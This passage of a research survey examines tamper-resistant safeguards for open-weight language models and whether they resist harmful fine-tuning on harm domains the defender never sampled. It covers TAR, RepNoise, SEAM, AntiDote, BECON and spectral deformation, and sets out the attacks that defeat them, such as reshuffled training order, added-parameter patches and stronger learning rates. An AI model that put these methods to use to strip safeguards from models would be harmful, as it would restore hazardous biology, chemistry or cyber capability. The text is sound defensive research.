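Most defences published after RepNoise are designed to withstand longer or harsher attacks, and few of their tests use harmful data that differs from the defender's own. The best known of these defences is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Like SOPHON, TAR trains the model against simulated attacks before release, but its model is an eight-billion-parameter language model rather than a small image classifier.

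### How TAR trains against attacks

TAR starts from a weaker safeguard. To remove dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use Random Mapping, which assigns every token a fixed random vector and trains the model to align its activations on hazardous text with those vectors. A second loss term preserves performance on harmless text. On WMDP's biology questions, Random Mapping alone lowers accuracy from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning then raises it to 61.6% on average.

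The second stage is meant to make the safeguard last. In each round, the developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, choosing the text and the learning rate at random from a short list. The developer then tests the copy on other hazardous text and calculates a loss that is low if the copy is still safe. The gradient of this loss shows how to make the copy safer, and the developer applies that change to the original weights. After 750 rounds, fine-tuning those weights on hazardous text should no longer make the model unsafe.

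The quantity to minimise is

λ₁ · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here θ is the original weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is the safety loss of the attacked copy. L_retain is low when the unattacked model still predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text have changed little. For biology, λ₁ is 4 and λ₂ is 1.

TAR, like SOPHON, only approximates the gradient. It treats the attack as a fixed change Δ, so that attack(θ) = θ + Δ, and uses the gradient at θ + Δ as if it were the gradient at θ. Because a 64-step attack contains shorter ones, TAR also measures safety every four steps, which gives sixteen samples from one run.

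The choice of L_TR strongly affects how well TAR works. Henderson and colleagues' earlier method raised the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps and left it low afterwards. TAR instead maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy has an upper limit, which is ln(128,256), or about 11.76, for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

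As the simulated attacks used in training grew from 8 steps to 64, real attacks needed more steps to make progress. A developer can therefore gain some resistance by using more computation, though the main experiments already needed eight large graphics processors.

### Three subjects and three models

Tamirisa and colleagues made separate models for biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested the biosecurity model against 26 attacks and each of the others against 24. Most attacks ran for 500 steps of 64 examples, or 32,000 in total. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP questions about the protected subject and on general knowledge questions outside it.

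| Subject | No defence | TAR at release | TAR after attack, average | TAR after the most successful attack | General knowledge, no defence / TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 68 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 38 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 36 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

On average, TAR kept 78% of the above-chance accuracy in biology inaccessible to the attacker, 91% in chemistry and 83% in cybersecurity. The four other methods compared did far worse, with average biology accuracy after attack ranging from 61.3% to 66.0%.

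However, an attacker needs only one attack that works, so the average makes the defence look stronger than it is. The most successful attack on the biology model restored almost all of the lost performance, reaching 68%. It trained a small set of added parameters, which none of the simulated attacks did. Attacks with a learning rate below the simulated range reached about 60%.

TAR can be trained to resist a particular attack once its developers know about it. An early version failed against attacks that combined harmless and hazardous text. After the team added such attacks to training, accuracy after the real attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This helps developers, but it also suggests that much of TAR's resistance is specific to the attacks used in training.

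TAR also causes a large drop in general knowledge at release, about 10.6 points on average. Attacks that fail to restore the hazardous knowledge tend to ruin the model, leaving its general accuracy low too. For example, when an ablation (a test with part of the method removed) left out Random Mapping, the biology model scored 47.3% on hazardous questions at release and only 35.5% after attacks that were supposed to teach it biology.

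Tamirisa and colleagues consider it acceptable for a model to break under hard training, because keeping it useful is the attacker's problem. That's reasonable, but the breakage makes the result harder to interpret for unseen domains, since a broken model resists training on harmful and harmless data alike.

Economics was the one harmless subject tested. After training on economics texts, the biology model's accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, and the chemistry model's rose from 58.6% to 62.8%. Neither model recovered much hazardous knowledge. But the learning rate was low, and training on hazardous text at the same rate had brought the biology model to about 60% accuracy on hazardous questions. Its improvement in economics may therefore only mean that training at a low rate works on any subject. The chemistry result is more encouraging, because training on hazardous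 text at that rate left the model at 27% to 30% on hazardous questions. Without an undefended model trained on the same economics texts, we can't tell whether either model learned at a normal speed.

### Which attacks used unfamiliar data

Only two of the 26 biology attacks used hazardous text from a source that TAR had not trained on. The simulated attacks in TAR's training drew on two collections of biology text, and these two attacks used a third, much larger one. Both left the model at 24% accuracy, no better than guessing.

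This is a better test of protection against a new dataset than RepNoise's HEx-PHI test. The two attacks used the same optimiser, batch size and learning rates as the simulated ones, so the main difference besides the attack's length was the source of the text. The same attacks brought the four other defended models to between 65% and 72%, so the new text was effective attack material. TAR's protection carried over to it.

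The subject was still biology, though, and the measure was still accuracy on the same WMDP questions. Tamirisa and colleagues couldn't find a second dataset of equal quality for chemistry or cybersecurity, so the attacks in those domains used the familiar hazardous text, harmless text or both.

None of the published attacks trained a model protected in one subject on hazardous text from another. As with the immunised image generators, the developers may not want such attacks to fail, because each model is supposed to keep its knowledge of other subjects.

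Tamirisa and colleagues also built a fourth model, intended to keep refusing harmful requests. For this model, L_TR is low when the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. The simulated attacks used harmful answers from a collection of conversations that the AI company Anthropic had published. The real attacks used a different dataset, Toxic-DPO, which contains 541 chats in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. The subjects may also have differed somewhat between the two datasets.

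After five such attacks, the TAR model held up slightly better than the ordinary safety-trained model, giving harmful answers to 63.9% of the test prompts on average, compared with 72.5%. (The paper's text gives TAR's figure as 61.7%.) At release, the TAR model was less safe, with 31.4% harmful answers compared with 14.7%, and its conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, down from 8.1.

None of the five attacks used Anthropic's conversations, so it is unclear whether the unfamiliar data weakened the defence or the defence was weak against everything.

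### From 5,000 steps to hundreds

The claims for TAR shrank between its first preprint and the conference version. The preprint claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on 28 attacks, according to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The conference version claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and describes 26 attacks.

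Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise by repeating the developers' own attacks on the released models. They used the original code and settings but shuffled the training examples, and they ran each attack five times with a different order each time.

This was enough to defeat both defences in some runs. With the medium and strong learning rates, the most harmful of the five RepNoise models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. TAR's results on hazardous biology questions also varied in three of the developers' attacks, each run for 1,000 steps. An attacker can rerun the training with another seed, so a defence that fails in one run out of five does not protect the model.

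Other small changes also mattered, such as running the same training with a different program or changing the wording around the test questions. Qi and colleagues conclude that evaluating these defences is itself difficult, and that developers should claim resistance only to the attacks they have examined. They compare such limited claims to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

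Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of the criticism and traced the problems to two mistakes. One was that the data meant to be harmless in TAR's training contained a good deal of hazardous text, so people could get at the supposedly missing knowledge just by changing their prompts. The team cleaned the data, trained new models, and reported that the weakness disappeared.

The other mistake was a software error that replaced the researchers' random seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented the examples only in orders already used in TAR's simulated training attacks. With the error corrected, the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps in every order they tried, but results at 1,000 steps depended on the order. As they point out, 500 steps is still far more than the 64 in the simulated attacks.

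Reordering the examples is a smaller change than any of the four shifts between an immunisation set and an attack set, because every example stays the same. If reordering can break a defence at 1,000 steps, there's little reason to expect the defence to last that long against a new subject.

### SEAM and AntiDote

SEAM, a defence from 2025, makes harmful training damage the rest of the model on purpose. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe its loss. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. A small training step of size η that lowers the harmful loss changes the harmless loss by about

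−η · |g_h| · |g_b| · cos(g_h, g_b).

SEAM trains the model so that the cosine between the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses is negative. Each step towards harmful answers then makes harmless answers worse, whereas a positive cosine would let both losses fall. For example, with gradients of length 1, a cosine of −0.8 and a step size of 0.01, the harmless loss rises by about 0.008 per step. Two other terms make the sampled harmful answers unlikely and keep refusals likely.

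SEAM's trap depends on the direction the attacker pushes the weights. It is set for gradients from the defender's sample of harmful data, and gradients from unfamiliar harmful data may point in a different direction. Protection would then extend to fraud, for example, only if learning fraud changed the weights in much the same way as learning the sampled harms. Kuo and colleagues' description gives no reason why the changes must be similar.

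Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote* (2026), replace the simulated fine-tuning with a second network that takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt and generates a small patch of added parameters meant to make the model comply. Training alternates between teaching this network to produce more damaging patches and, with the network held fixed, teaching the model to prefer refusals even with the patches in place. The developer then removes the patches and trains the model on harmless tasks to preserve its abilities.

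Generating a patch takes much less computation than fine-tuning a copy for 64 steps, and the team needed only three mid-sized processors for its experiments. But AntiDote's training never includes real fine-tuning attacks, so the defence can work against a real attack only if the generated patches resemble the changes that such an attack makes.

The harmful prompts came from the BeaverTails and Do-Not-Answer collections and covered 16 categories of harm. Sanyal and colleagues hope this variety teaches the model a general notion of unsafe activation patterns, but they trained on all 16 categories rather than leaving some out to test this.

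AntiDote and other defences were tested on ten models by fine-tuning them on data that was one-fifth harmful and four-fifths harmless. Depending on the model, AntiDote kept the share of harmful answers between 5.1% and 9.8%, while models with ordinary safety training reached 31.5% to 44.2%. Across the ten models, the average share was 7.4% for AntiDote, 29.0% for TAR, 37.9% for RepNoise and 38.6% for ordinary safety training. Booster, a defence that trains the model so that a step of harmful training helps the attacker less, came close to AntiDote with 9.6%.

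The article's main text doesn't name the source of the harmful fifth of the data, so the size of the shift is unknown. If the source was BeaverTails, the result is another success on familiar data, but if it was something quite different, AntiDote may have generalised better than any earlier defence.

Sanyal and colleagues also report 52 attacks, which vary mainly in method rather than in the harms they cover. The attacks include trick prompts, changes to internal activations and changes to the weights.

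### New test questions and new attack data

Each of these experiments uses three sets of harmful material: the immunisation set, the attack set, and the questions the researchers ask after the attack. New questions and new attack data test different things but are easy to confuse.

Suppose a developer immunises a model on BeaverTails, an attacker fine-tunes it on BeaverTails, and the developer then tests it on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A low harmfulness score would mean that the attack failed to make the model harmful in general, including on requests not used for training. But this tests the defence only against fine-tuning on BeaverTails. An attacker who fine-tunes on HarmBench-style answers might succeed immediately.

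Several of the tests get their variety from the questions they use. Qi and colleagues rated the attacked RepNoise models on HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench as well as BeaverTails. Sanyal and colleagues drew their 1,300 test instructions from five sources, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two collections of harmful requests. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM and TAR on Anthropic's conversations, then asked questions from BeaverTails, HarmBench and a third collection.

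The table lists what developers changed between defence and attack in their own fine-tuning tests. The TAR rows for the three subjects give accuracy on hazardous questions, and the last two rows give the share of harmful answers.

| Defence | Immunisation set | Attack set | Shift in the data | Result (no special defence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, biosecurity | Two collections of biology text | One of the same collections | None, or new examples | 24–68%, average 37% (70.5%) |
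| TAR, biosecurity | Two collections of biology text | A third collection of biology text | New dataset, same subject | 24% (70.5%) |
| TAR, chemical security | A private collection of chemistry text | The same collection, harmless text or both | None, or new examples | Average 27% (47.8%) |
| TAR, cybersecurity | Reports on solved hacking puzzles | The same collection, harmless text or both | None, or new examples | Average 29% (46.4%) |
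| TAR, refusals | Anthropic's conversations | Toxic-DPO | New dataset | 63.9% (72.5%) |
| AntiDote | BeaverTails and Do-Not-Answer | One-fifth harmful data from an unnamed source | Unknown | 5.1–9.8% (31.5–44.2%) |

In TAR's tests on new data, protection held fully in biology but was slight for refusals. The biology safeguard had a narrower job, because it only had to block one subject and was allowed to do so by letting the model become unusable. No row in this table tests an attack on a subject that the defender deliberately left out. RepNoise's test on omitted BeaverTails categories was weak, but it is still more relevant to unseen domains than anything in the table.

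### Test suites with stronger attacks

Developers choose the attacks used to test their own defences, and these may happen to be ones the defence resists well. *TamperBench* reduces this problem by searching for the most effective attack settings. For each model and attack, it tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the one that makes the model's answers most harmful, provided that the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge test, falls by no more than a tenth. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

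Without the limit on lost knowledge, the search can select badly damaged models whose answers only look harmful. When the search ignored this loss, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models in the main comparison, including five with published defences, scored at least 0.74 after their worst attack. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

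TamperBench tested seven defences on three models, using the original developers' recommended settings. Four defences, including Booster, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and attackers could still make those models harmful.

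Booster's failure is surprising given its 9.6% in Sanyal and colleagues' comparison, but the strength of the attack is a likely explanation. TamperBench also tested a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. With Booster's settings adjusted to that attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B was 0.07, compared with 0.56 without a defence. Against the full-strength version, no setting of Booster brought any of the three models below 0.82. Booster may therefore protect well against a little harmful material in an otherwise harmless dataset but poorly against a determined attacker.

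The same caution applies to AntiDote. Its main test also diluted the harmful data, though to 20% rather than 2%, and Booster did nearly as well there. TamperBench doesn't include AntiDote or SEAM, so neither has a result under the same search.

TamperBench also doesn't measure how protection changes with distance from the immunisation set. Its attacks differ in method, language and style of training data, and the seven defences come with different immunisation data, so a failure could have several causes. In most cases, the defences also gave too little protection against strong attacks for its extent to be worth measuring.

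Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, follow the model throughout an attack instead of testing it only at the end. They fine-tune each model for 500 steps and pause every 100 steps to measure safety and capability. Safety is the error rate on WMDP's biology questions, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. Their score is

∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt,

the area under the product of the two curves. Because of the multiplication, a model gets little credit for staying ignorant of biology if it has forgotten everything else.

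The TAR model came last of eleven, with a score of 0.145 in the table of results and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety of 0.917 would be excellent on its own, but its average capability was only 0.144. Judging by both figures, the model was probably broken. Guessing among four options gives an error rate of 75%, so the model's rate of 92% means it mostly failed to give a usable answer. This agrees with Tamirisa and colleagues' own remark that general accuracy is low after a failed attack.

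One weakness of the score is that it doesn't compare a model with its undefended version. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, came first with 0.358. A model that never knew much hazardous biology gets a high safety score even if an attacker could teach it easily. Among the Llama models, one with a different defence scored 0.321 and a closely related undefended model scored 0.316, a tiny difference given that each test had only 100 questions.

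All these suites test only resistance to training. Kuo and colleagues found that some safeguards also fail without any fine-tuning, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is therefore an incomplete test.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-mini did well because its developers trained it on carefully selected and synthetic text. If so, Phi-3-mini would be an accidental case of pretraining-data filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, proposes removing hazardous text before pretraining, the long first round of training, to keep the model from acquiring hazardous knowledge. TAR and RepNoise instead try to block access to knowledge that a model already has.

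Removing a filtered model's refusals therefore isn't enough. The attacker also has to find suitable text and teach the model the subject.

Filtering should also generalise differently. RepNoise resisted harmful fine-tuning on new categories from a familiar dataset but failed on a new dataset. Filtering doesn't train a model against a particular dataset, so new wording or formatting shouldn't help an attacker much, as long as the filter caught most of the relevant text. However, removing text about one subject shouldn't protect against harmful fine-tuning on another. Removing text about dangerous viruses doesn't make a model worse at fraud, so fine-tuning it for fraud should work as well as on any other model.

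Some harms can't be filtered out this way. Hate speech and harassment need little specialist knowledge, and a model that had read nothing about deception or violence would miss much of history and literature. Filtering is therefore best suited to narrow technical subjects, and even there it removes text with legitimate uses. TamperBench tests only defences that preserve refusals, so the poor results it reports aren't evidence against filtering.

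A filter can cover several subjects, but the developer has to name each one before pretraining begins. TAR's developers could add a missed attack to the practice rounds and train again for a few hundred rounds, but a developer who discovers a missed subject in the pretraining data has to repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of building the model.

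## Is there a theoretical reason to expect protection on unseen domains?

The theories behind these defences give little reason to expect protection on unseen domains. Most of their guarantees cover only training on the harmful dataset the defender used. The exception is a method that slows down training on all data. It should resist unseen harms too, but it stops people from training the model on anything harmless.

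### Removing information about harmful text

RepNoise's theory treats fine-tuning as a path through the space of possible weights. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, ask how likely training is to get from the released weights θ₀ to the weights θ* that minimise the loss L on a harmful dataset D. They simplify an earlier result by other researchers to

probability of reaching θ* ≈ exp(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)]) × reachability.

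The first factor depends only on the loss at the two ends of the path, while reachability depends on the gradients along the possible paths between them. The defender can change only the starting point.

Rosati and colleagues then argue that the best starting point is the one that minimises I(X; Z), the mutual information between harmful texts X from D and the model's activations Z. The model computes its output Y from Z, and processing can't add information, so

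I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z).

If the activations revealed nothing about the text, neither could the output, which is the reason for RepNoise's noise term.

The formula fits the rest of the method less well. RepNoise also raises the harmful loss, which Rosati and colleagues say makes both factors less favourable to the attacker. But the first factor equals exp(L(θ₀) − L(θ*)), so raising the starting loss increases it, which favours the attacker. They call the formula a simplified approximation, which may explain the mismatch.

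The argument covers only texts from D. If D were hate speech, a network could minimise I(X; Z) perfectly by turning its activations for hate speech into noise and leaving everything else alone, yet it would process fraud as well as before. A real defence also has to preserve information about harmless text, and the theory doesn't determine whether the defence would remove or preserve information about an unseen harm. RepNoise's failure on HEx-PHI is consistent with this.

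### The shape of the harmful loss

Another approach is to make the harmful loss hard to descend. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analyse this through the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its condition number is

κ = σ_max/σ_min,

the largest curvature divided by the smallest. When κ is 1, the loss is shaped like a round bowl and the gradient points straight to the bottom. When κ is large, it resembles a long, narrow valley. Steps have to be short to avoid overshooting the steep sides, so progress along the gently sloping floor is slow. For a bowl-shaped loss and a suitable fixed step size,

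(distance to the best weights after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × (initial distance)².

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunised if its features make κ much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw inputs, those features do not make κ larger for the harmless task, and the model still does the harmless task well.

Their theory covers linear models, and it assumes that the attacker keeps the released feature extractor θ and trains only a new final layer. In that case, the Hessian is

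H = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX,

where X now stands for the table of training inputs and K describes how those inputs vary together. Whether immunisation is possible depends on the angles between the main directions of variation in the harmful and harmless data. If the directions line up perfectly, no θ can make κ as large as possible for one dataset and as small as possible for the other.

The formula also applies to a new harmful dataset, which has its own K. If the new dataset's inputs vary in much the same way as the defender's, training on it will have a similarly large κ. If they don't, κ could be large or small.

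The Hessian H doesn't depend on the labels, so a new task on the same inputs has the same condition number κ. Any immunity therefore extends to every task on those inputs, including harmless ones. In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, identifying gender and identifying professions used the same biographies, so by Zheng and colleagues' definition, no linear model could be immune to one task and open to the other.

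Henderson and colleagues' model nevertheless resisted learning gender while still identifying professions. The two results are compatible because the model wasn't linear, and also because κ describes only the worst case. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, so κ is 1,000. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent removes all the error in the first direction in one step, but needs about 4,600 steps to remove 99% of the error in the second. A task that requires movement only in the first direction is easy despite the large κ, and an unseen harm could be such a task.

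*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes a related objection. The inequality above is an upper limit on the remaining distance, so it guarantees only a minimum training speed, and training can be fast even when that minimum is low. The paper also adapts Zheng and colleagues' method to Llama-2-7B and fine-tunes the model on data that is one-fifth harmful. Between 28% and 39% of the model's answers were then harmful, depending on the harmless task in the mixture, compared with 24% to 36% for a model given ordinary safety training instead. However, a competing team made the adaptation, and the original theory was not about language models.

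### BECON: flat regions as well as curvature

The competing method, BECON, rests on a lower limit for the harmful loss that remains, which is what a defender needs. Let G₀ be the gap between the harmful loss at release and its minimum, and Gₜ the gap after t steps. For small learning rates, the result has the form

Gₜ ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ·G₀ − c·S,

where c depends mainly on the learning rate and S is a weighted sum of the squared gradient lengths during the attack. A large κ keeps the first term close to G₀. Small gradients keep S small. The defender should therefore aim for a harmful loss that is both badly shaped and nearly flat.

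To flatten the loss, BECON takes a short trial step in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, and training penalises the resulting fall. For a step of length ρ, the fall is about ρ times the gradient's length. Calculating the exact curvature of a large model would take too much computation, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and calculates a gradient for each. It then shortens the shortest gradient and lengthens the longest, as rough substitutes for lowering σ_min and raising σ_max.

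A small gradient could also mean that the model has already learned the harmful task. BECON avoids this by continuing to train on refusals, and at release only 0.7% of the defended model's answers were harmful.

The inequality guarantees less in practice than it appears to. S includes the gradients at every step of the attack, but BECON flattens the loss only around the released weights. Once an attacker gets past the flat region, the gradients can grow and the limit may become useless. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and steps that each use the whole dataset, but neither assumption holds when people fine-tune language models.

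The main problem for unseen domains is that G, κ and S are all properties of the loss on one dataset. At the same weights, the loss on hate speech may be flat while the loss on fraud is steep.

### What BECON's experiments found

The first experiments simulate a customer who submits 1,000 examples, one-fifth of them harmful, to a fine-tuning service. Across three models and three harmless tasks, BECON had the lowest share of harmful answers in eight of the nine combinations. For Llama-2-7B with school mathematics as the harmless task, BECON's share was 3.7%, compared with 9.1% for Booster and 23.9% for ordinary safety training. The share was 10.4% with flattening alone and 20.1% with the curvature terms alone, so both parts contributed.

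Attacks that use only harmful data are closer to the open-weight threat model. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B after increasingly long attacks.

| Defence | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

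BECON worked well against the shortest attack, but by 50 epochs half of its answers were harmful. Booster, which doesn't rely on a theory of curvature, did about equally well. These results come from single runs, and RepNoise's lead at 20 epochs was due to chance. Over three seeds, RepNoise averaged 32.3% harmful answers, compared with 25.6% for BECON. The comparison also includes no undefended model, so it doesn't show how long any of the defences delayed the attack. The researchers conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

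BECON was also combined with an existing method for removing hazardous biology knowledge from the language model Zephyr-7B. After three epochs of training on the removed material, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 26% to 51% with the existing method alone and stayed at 26% with BECON added. The attack used examples from the set the defender had used to remove the knowledge.

BECON left most harmless abilities intact. After further training, the defended model scored 93.5% on judging the sentiment of film reviews (against 93.9% for the undefended model), 88.5% on sorting news by topic (against 84.1%) and 16.0% on school mathematics (against 18.2%). These are final accuracies, so they don't show whether the defended model needed more training steps to reach them.

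To test unfamiliar attack data, the researchers immunised Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails as usual, then replaced the harmful part of the customer's data with PureBad-100, a small harmful dataset from another team. With one-tenth of the data harmful, BECON kept harmful answers between 2.5% and 3.0%, compared with 11.3% to 15.8% for ordinary safety training. On the mathematics task, BECON's figure was 2.5% with PureBad-100 and 2.2% with the same proportion of BeaverTails data.

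Protection therefore held almost fully when the dataset changed, which is more encouraging than RepNoise's result on HEx-PHI. But the attack was much milder, since harmless examples outnumbered harmful ones nine to one, and the test questions still came from BeaverTails. None of the experiments left a category of harm out of the immunisation set, and the researchers warn that protection may weaken against harms that differ substantially from those in it.

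### Slowing all training

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* examines how to make training slow regardless of the data. The number of training steps needed grows with the distance to the target weights and with the largest curvature of the loss. Curvature is easier to control than distance, which is hard to increase because a pretrained model usually starts close to good weights for a new task.

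Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds about 2 divided by the largest curvature. A curvature of 10 allows a learning rate of up to 0.2, while a curvature of 100 million allows only 0.00000002. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about 0.000001, so a curvature of 100 million leaves no workable rate for them.

The paper's method, spectral deformation, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs most) without changing what the model outputs. The researchers prove that the largest curvature is at least

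σ₁(W) × factors from the rest of the network,

where σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of an altered matrix W. The training data affect only the other factors. Unless those factors are close to zero, a big enough multiplier makes the curvature enormous on any dataset. The method needs no harmful examples to alter the weights, so in a sense every harmful domain is unseen, and the theory covers them all.

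The experiments mostly agree with the theory. With a multiplier of one million, Llama-3.1-8B broke down within about ten steps in every run, whether the attacker used hazardous biology text or BeaverTails. Before any attack, scores on general tests changed by at most about one percentage point, even with a multiplier of one billion.

A smaller multiplier can help the attacker. With a multiplier of 10,000 and the lowest learning rate, attacks with BeaverTails ended after 13 steps on average, with a mean harmfulness score of 0.62. The unaltered model took 293 steps to reach the same score. Training broke down in at least one of the three defended runs, but the other models may have become harmful very quickly. The researchers explain that steeper gradients speed up learning as long as training stays stable.

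They list as a limitation that the method blocks training on all distributions, including harmless ones. They also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of such defences, with effort that grows only linearly with model size. They therefore consider these methods more useful for preventing accidental loss of safeguards than for stopping determined attackers.

### Resisting some training but not all

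RepNoise and spectral deformation make opposite trade-offs between trainability and protection on unseen harmful questions. A model defended with RepNoise learned five harmless tasks about as well as the original model did, though all five involved turning text into structured data. Its protection failed on a new set of harmful questions. Spectral deformation should protect against any harmful questions, but it fails the trainability condition completely.

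The harder goal is selective resistance across domains: blocking harms the defender never sampled while still allowing harmless training. This requires a property that the unseen harms share with the sampled ones but not with harmless tasks. The shared refusal mechanism is a plausible candidate. Such a property is harder to find when an attack has to teach the model a skill, because making toxins has more in common with ordinary chemistry than with hate speech.

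*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* suggests that future versions could slow training only on particular kinds of data. This might make it possible to train the model on other data, but the developer would again have to choose which data to slow, and the model might be unprotected against harms outside that choice.

### A toy model

A simple calculation illustrates how similar two harms must be for protection against one to extend to the other. It doesn't describe any published defence.

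Let the unit vector a be the direction of the gradient for harmful domain A, and suppose a defence makes movement along a 100 times slower without affecting any other direction. Domain B has a gradient of length g, and its cosine with a is c. Its gradient is therefore

g·(c·a + s·b), with c² + s² = 1,

where b is a unit vector at right angles to a.

Without the defence, one small step with learning rate η lowers B's loss by about η·g². With the defence, the part of the step along a shrinks to a hundredth, and the loss falls by

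η·g²·(0.01c² + s²) = η·g²·(1 − 0.99c²).

The initial slowdown on B is therefore 1/(1 − 0.99c²).

| Cosine between A and B | Share of the original loss decrease | Initial slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 20% | 5 times |
| 0.99 | 3% | 34 times |
| 1 | 1% | 100 times |

Even at a cosine of 0.9, the slowdown drops from a factor of 100 to 5.0. Strengthening the defence along a until it blocked that direction completely would raise the factor only to 5.3, because B's loss can still fall along b.

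Slowing more directions protects better against B, but it also slows harmless tasks more. Suppose the defender samples four harmful domains whose gradients are at right angles to one another, and B has a cosine of 0.45 with each. Slowing one of these directions slows B by a factor of 1.25, while slowing all four slows it by a factor of 5. A harmless task with a cosine of 0.3 to each direction would be slowed by a factor of 1.1 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

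The model describes only the first step. Gradients change direction during training, so an attack on B might succeed entirely along unprotected directions, or it might stall because it needs some movement along direction a. An attacker could also offset a modest slowdown by raising the learning rate.

The quantity c compares the changes that training would make to the weights, so the similarities researchers have found between harms in activations can't be used in its place.

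### What the domain-adaptation bound leaves open

Learning theory does have a well-known result about unseen domains, from *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* by Ben-David and colleagues (2010). Let h be a classifier trained on a source domain S and used on a target domain T. Then

error on T ≤ error on S + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

The term ½·d(S, T) measures how much the domains differ for classifiers of the type in use. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of such classifiers, between how often the two disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on the two domains that any single classifier of that type can achieve. If the error on S is 2%, ½·d is 10% and λ is 3%, the error on T is at most 15%.

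This is relevant to a defence that has to recognise harmful requests. If fraud and hate speech look similar to the model and one rule identifies both, recognition learned on one should work on the other. But for large language models, the bound is probably too loose to be useful. They can often distinguish two collections of text by style alone, which pushes ½·d towards its maximum of 1, where the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

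Even a tight version of Ben-David and colleagues' bound would only give an upper limit on the errors a model makes on T before anyone trains it there. Harmful fine-tuning changes the model, so one that recognises every fraudulent request on release day could still lose its refusals after 20 steps of training on fraud. The defender needs a lower limit on the number of steps it takes to learn T, derived from the number it takes to learn S.

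## What experiments would measure generalisation across harmful domains?

No theory gives that limit yet, so researchers have to measure how quickly a defended model learns an unseen harm. They could start with two tests that Rosati and colleagues proposed. One leaves out a BeaverTails category, and the other uses harmful questions to attack a model immunised on toxic text. Rosati and colleagues consider it an open question how much protection to realistically expect across domains.

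Each proposal pairs one immunisation set with one attack set, and the result from a single pair is hard to interpret. If a model immunised on toxic text fails when attacked with harmful questions, the defence may be narrow, or harmful questions may be an attack strong enough to break any defence. Experiments would need to test several defences against several attacks to distinguish these explanations.

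### Crossing defences with attacks

Suppose researchers choose eight harmful domains: toxic text continuation, and questions about hate speech, fraud, privacy violation, violence, self-harm, hacking and dangerous chemistry. They immunise a separate copy of the same model on each domain and keep one undefended copy. They then attack all nine models with each domain. Of the 64 combinations of a defence and an attack, 8 use the same domain for both and the other 56 test cross-domain generalisation.

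The full set of results makes it possible to tell a narrow defence from a strong attack. A model immunised on fraud has a narrow defence if it resists only fraud. Toxic text is a strong attack if it breaks nearly every defended model while the other attacks break only two or three.

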